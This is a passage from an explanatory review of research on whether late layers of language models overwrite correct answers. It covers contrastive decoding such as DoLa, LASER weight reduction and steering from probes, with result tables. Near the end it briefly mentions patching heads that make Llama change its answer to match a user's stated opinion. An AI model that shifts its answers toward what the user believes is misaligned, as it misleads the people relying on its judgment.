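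Štefánik and colleagues also tested how much of the apparent potential was luck. On ARC-AGI, two-thirds of the patterns that a search had accepted failed when the researchers reordered the answer options. In another experiment, they followed two smaller models through training and compared the standard run with ten alternative patterns, counting an alternative only if it gave the right answer in two independent attempts. Choosing the best pattern for each question would still have beaten the standard run by 6 to 24 points. So the networks can reach more right answers than they normally give, but the researchers have no reliable way to tell which pattern to use.

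Repeating layers also requires more computation, so a fair test has to compare it with other ways of improving the model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated a fixed block of layers for every token, which increased computation by about a quarter. Without further training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder problems, but neither change was statistically significant.

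They then trained Qwen3.5 models with and without the repeated block on the same data. The block raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 48.3% but did not help the models with 4 or 9 billion. Making the small model stop reasoning in time to write an answer raised its accuracy to 54% without the block. When both versions used this rule, the block still added a few points.

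If late layers overwrite a finished answer, skipping them should often restore it. In the DeepSeek model, however, Štefánik and colleagues found that nearly all the layer patterns that corrected school mathematics errors repeated some layers, and that no confirmed correction on ARC-AGI came from skipping alone. In the 2026 search by Li and colleagues, skipping alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the easiest problems from 37.7% to 45.3%, while repeating alone raised it to 55.0%. Many of these errors therefore look more like unfinished computations than overwritten answers, although an extra pass could also strengthen a correct answer enough that the late layers don't overwrite it.

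## Can contrasting layers or editing late components restore correct answers?

Early exit skips the late layers because they may introduce errors, whereas layer contrast runs the whole network, compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer, and favours the words that gained probability in between. Other researchers have tried to correct the network itself, by simplifying the weights of its late layers or by steering it as it runs.

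### How layer contrast works

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced the best-known version and tested it on Meta's first Llama models. At every token, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, N. It then gives each word x the score

score(x) = ln q_N(x) − ln q_M(x)

where q_N and q_M are the word's probabilities at the two layers. A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa considers only words that have at least a tenth of the top word's probability at the last layer. Otherwise a word that rose from one in a billion to one in a million could win.

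In Chuang and colleagues' example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is fairly probable at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones. Suppose "Seattle" goes from 60% to 50% and "Olympia" from 5% to 40%. The model would normally answer "Seattle". DoLa compares the ratios of later to earlier probability, 0.83 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", and gives "Olympia" a probability of 91%.

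Contrasting layers works if late layers add facts, as Chuang and colleagues assume. They noticed that the predictions read from LLaMA-7B's layers kept changing in the last few layers when the model had to produce a name or a date, but settled around the middle layers for words such as "the".

If late layers instead override the right answer, DoLa makes the error worse. Suppose the right answer falls from 88% at layer M to 12% at the end, while a wrong one rises from 12% to 88%. The ratios are 0.14 and 7.3, so DoLa raises the wrong answer to 98%. With two candidates, and z for the log-odds of the right one,

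new z = z_N − z_M

In an override, z, the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one, is positive at the middle layer and negative at the final layer. If DoLa contrasts with that middle layer, it subtracts a positive number from a negative one, so the result is always negative and the wrong answer wins. DoLa can also reverse a correct final answer. If the correct answer's probability falls from 85% at the earlier layer to 80% at the final layer, DoLa gives it 41%, and the wrong answer wins.

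DoLa can still correct an override if it happens to choose a layer from before the right answer took the lead. Suppose z rises from −3 to +2 and ends at −1. Contrasting the final layer with the layer where z was −3 gives −1 − (−3) = 2, which puts the right answer back in the lead.

### Little gain beyond the first Llama models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. With DoLa, the share of questions on which the correct option scored highest rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in LLaMA-7B, but changed by only −1.2 to +0.6 points in the three larger models. The share of probability that went to true options rose by 13 to 23 points in all four models.

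Da Silva and colleagues found that the original study had miscalculated these results. It had added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens without first applying the softmax, an omission that can favour answers because of their length. With the softmax applied, LLaMA-7B's share of probability on true options rose from 41% to 52%, rather than to 64%.

They then tested ten models on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, in which a model picks the factually correct continuation of a news text. The table shows percent accuracy.

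| Model | TruthfulQA | With DoLa | FACTOR | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

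Only the first Llama model improved clearly on both tests. The researchers used each model's highest-scoring DoLa settings, so the comparison, if anything, favours DoLa.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failure to right and wrong answers starting to gain probability at the same layer, so a contrast with an earlier layer hardly separates them. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the early readings contain little information. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the readings that DoLa chose had an average entropy of 11.75, while the maximum for this model's vocabulary, with every token equally probable, is 11.76. If q_M is the same for every token, subtracting its logarithm changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

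### Revised versions

PruneCD replaces the early-layer prediction with the output of a copy of the model that lacks some layers. To choose which layers to leave out, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time and picked those whose removal most reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA. The method favours words to which the full model assigns a higher probability than the copy does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 42.8% on TruthfulQA and from 77.2% to 81.4% on school mathematics, but only from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA. The model still generated text at 94% of its normal speed.

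PruneCD provides a better contrast, but it is not designed to restore overwritten answers. It searches for layers whose removal makes the model less accurate. Removing a layer that overwrites many correct answers would make the model more accurate, so the search would not select it.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single layer. For each candidate word, they take its probabilities at a range of middle and late layers and divide them by their sum, which gives shares s_l. They then compute

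H(x) = −Σ_l s_l · ln s_l

new probability of x ∝ e^(−λ·H(x)) · q_N(x)

where λ sets the strength. A word whose probability is concentrated in a few layers has a low H and gains. Wu and colleagues intend this to reward sharp late rises, but H ignores the order of the layers, so a word that peaks in the middle and then falls benefits as well. If the right answer goes from 88% to 50% to 12% while the wrong one goes from 12% to 50% to 88%, both have the same H, and the wrong answer stays ahead.

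The method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.9 points in Llama-2-7B-chat and by 0.3 points in the 70-billion-parameter version. The gain on TriviaQA was larger, from 44.4% to 46.9%. In the same study, DoLa lowered accuracy on the expert part of FACTOR from 64.8% to 47.9%. That part has 236 questions, so DoLa changed at least 40 correct answers to wrong ones.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) kept DoLa's formula but changed how it picks the earlier layer. On TruthfulQA, DoLa had chosen layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the earliest one allowed, more than 80% of the time. One of the new rules picks the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest tokens. LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 25.3% without either method, 34.6% with DoLa and 33.4% with this rule, though the rule did better than DoLa on the measures that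 count several true options. In Mistral-7B, DoLa and the new rules all raised accuracy from about 31% to 35%.

The Mistral result conflicts with the table above, where DoLa made no difference to this model. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation, so the scoring flaw may explain the conflict.

They also counted individual answers in LLaMA-33B. Of 817 questions, 111 were answered correctly only with DoLa, and 87 only with a rule that picks the layer with the most widely spread attention. The choice of layer therefore changed whether the answer was correct on 198 questions, but DoLa came out ahead by only 24.

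### Layer contrast on confident errors

Huang and colleagues tested layer contrast on factual errors that a model had given at least 95% probability. They subtracted a constant multiple of one layer's logits, using the same layer for every token. In one experiment they tried 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and accepted only settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers. The best of these had a net gain of 2 to 4 answers. A stronger contrast with layer 20 of Mistral-7B corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 correct answers. One setting on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected 2 errors and spoiled 198 correct answers.

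A larger experiment tested up to 600 errors and as many correct answers per model. An error counted as eliminated if the model gave the right answer or declined to answer. The experiment also reran each model with ordinary decoding, which changed some answers by itself.

| Model | Correct answers spoiled by contrast | Net gain with contrast | Net gain with ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | +34 | +21 |
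| Qwen3-8B | 117 | −83 | +3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | +14 | +17 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 7 | +2 | −3 |

Compared with ordinary decoding, contrast helped slightly in two models, made almost no difference in Llama and did serious damage in Qwen.

These errors are a poor test of whether overrides can be reversed, because the middle layers rarely contained the right answer. At the output, the right answer's logit was about 10 lower than the wrong one's on average, a gap too large for any mild adjustment to close. It corresponds to odds of roughly 22,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer.

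### Adding an earlier layer back in

Some methods for vision-language models are based on the assumption that late layers override earlier ones. *MLLM can see?* (2024) reports that earlier layers assign higher probability to objects that are actually in the picture, and that prior knowledge makes the correct words less probable in the final layers. The paper also reports that models describe fewer objects that aren't there when its method, DeCo, uses the earlier layers to correct the final prediction.

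In simplified form, such a method adds the earlier reading instead of subtracting it:

new z = z_N + α · z_M

If the right answer has log-odds of +2 at the earlier layer and −0.5 at the last, an α of 0.5 gives +0.5 and restores it. But if the earlier layer was wrong, at −2, and the last layer corrected this to +0.5, the same α gives −0.5 and undoes the correction. If the log-odds fall from +2 to −2, restoring the answer takes an α above 1, which gives the earlier layer more weight than the last one. Adding layers therefore has the same problem as averaging them.

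### Simplifying the late MLPs

A permanent edit changes the weights, so it needs no extra work when the model runs. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that some models answer more questions correctly after losing most of the detail in a late MLP. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a weight matrix W into simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

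W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The method, LASER, keeps the strongest pieces and deletes the rest, often more than 90% of them. For each model and task, the researchers searched for the best matrix and amount of reduction on 20% of the questions, then tested the edited model on the other 80%. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Task | GPT-J | With LASER | Llama 2 7B | With LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
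| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |

In GPT-J, simplifying the MLPs hurt performance in the early layers and began to help around layer 20 of 28. Simplifying the attention matrices helped little. On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. LASER's gains were largest for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

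These results fit the idea that late layers favor common words, which *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) also supports. The paper traces this preference to simple statistics of which word follows which, such as "the" after "in", and finds that trimming late MLPs helps a model infer the answer from the context instead. However, a reply that starts with "the" can still continue to the right name, so part of the gain on CounterFact may come from changing the first word rather than recovering the fact. Sharma and colleagues also did not check whether the right answer ranked first before the MLP they edited, so some of the errors they corrected may not have been overrides.

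The edits seem to do little harm. On CounterFact, stronger reductions added correct answers without losing earlier ones, and GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. But the researchers chose a separate edit for each task, so no single edited model had all the gains in the table. Deng's experiments with simplified late MLPs in Qwen2.5 models also suggest that this kind of edit can undo corrections made by late layers.

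### Medical hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information that a probe finds can be used to correct a model. Of the 400 patient messages they wrote or collected, 144 described a hazard that needed urgent action, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged 65 of these. A linear probe on the model's layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that a random hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one.

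They tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- In Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the values of concepts related to the hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a state into many separate features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values from successful cases.
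- They subtracted the average state of missed hazards from that of detected ones at layer 22 and added the resulting direction while the model ran.
- They did the same at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
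| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Only strong steering in the late layers corrected clearly more cases than it spoiled, but it still left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers computed the steering directions from the same cases they used to test them. The table also leaves out any new false alarms among the 256 harmless messages.

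Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what the model encodes and what it does. They get this figure by subtracting the 45% of hazards that Qwen flagged from the probe's 98%, but these are different measures. Their program also looked for fixed keywords in the replies and missed many warnings. With a better program, the share of flagged hazards rose to 73% without any intervention.

The probe could also have relied on which collection a message came from instead of whether it was hazardous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only the collection would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe scored higher, but it already exceeded 0.95 in the early layers, where differences in writing style should be easy to detect.

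The logit lens showed no override either. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" ranked around 13,000th on average at the last layer even when the model flagged the hazard. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can encode information without fully using it than that late layers discard correct answers.

### What a repair costs

Many of these experiments used about as many errors as correct answers, or only errors. In ordinary use, correct answers usually outnumber errors, so the harm counts for more. If a model's accuracy is a, and a method corrects a share f of its errors and spoils a share b of its correct answers, then

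gain = f · (1 − a) − b · a

The method helps only while a is below f / (f + b). The table applies this to four interventions, assuming f and b stay the same when accuracy changes.

| Intervention | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Helps if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away from caution, chess puzzles | 46% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Steering at layer 23, medical hazards | 24% | 6% | 80% |
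| Contrast with layer 20, Mistral-7B | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| Layer contrast, Qwen3-8B | 6% | 20% | 23% |

The chess result is by far the best, and it comes from an edit that targets a suspected cause, tested on positions where that cause does the most harm. Other targeted edits also helped in cases where the suspected cause was harmful. Removing false induction heads from GPT-J helped on prompts with false labels and did little harm on prompts with true ones. Patching opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B worked on questions selected because the model had changed its answer to match a stated opinion.

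Such edits require knowing what has gone wrong. The opinion-head patch also needs a second run without the user's opinion, and anyone who has that run can use its answer instead. General methods such as DoLa don't need a diagnosis, but they apply the same correction to inputs that the model already handles well. Basu and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of running a probe alongside the model to flag likely errors for a person to check, which would leave the model's correct answers unchanged.
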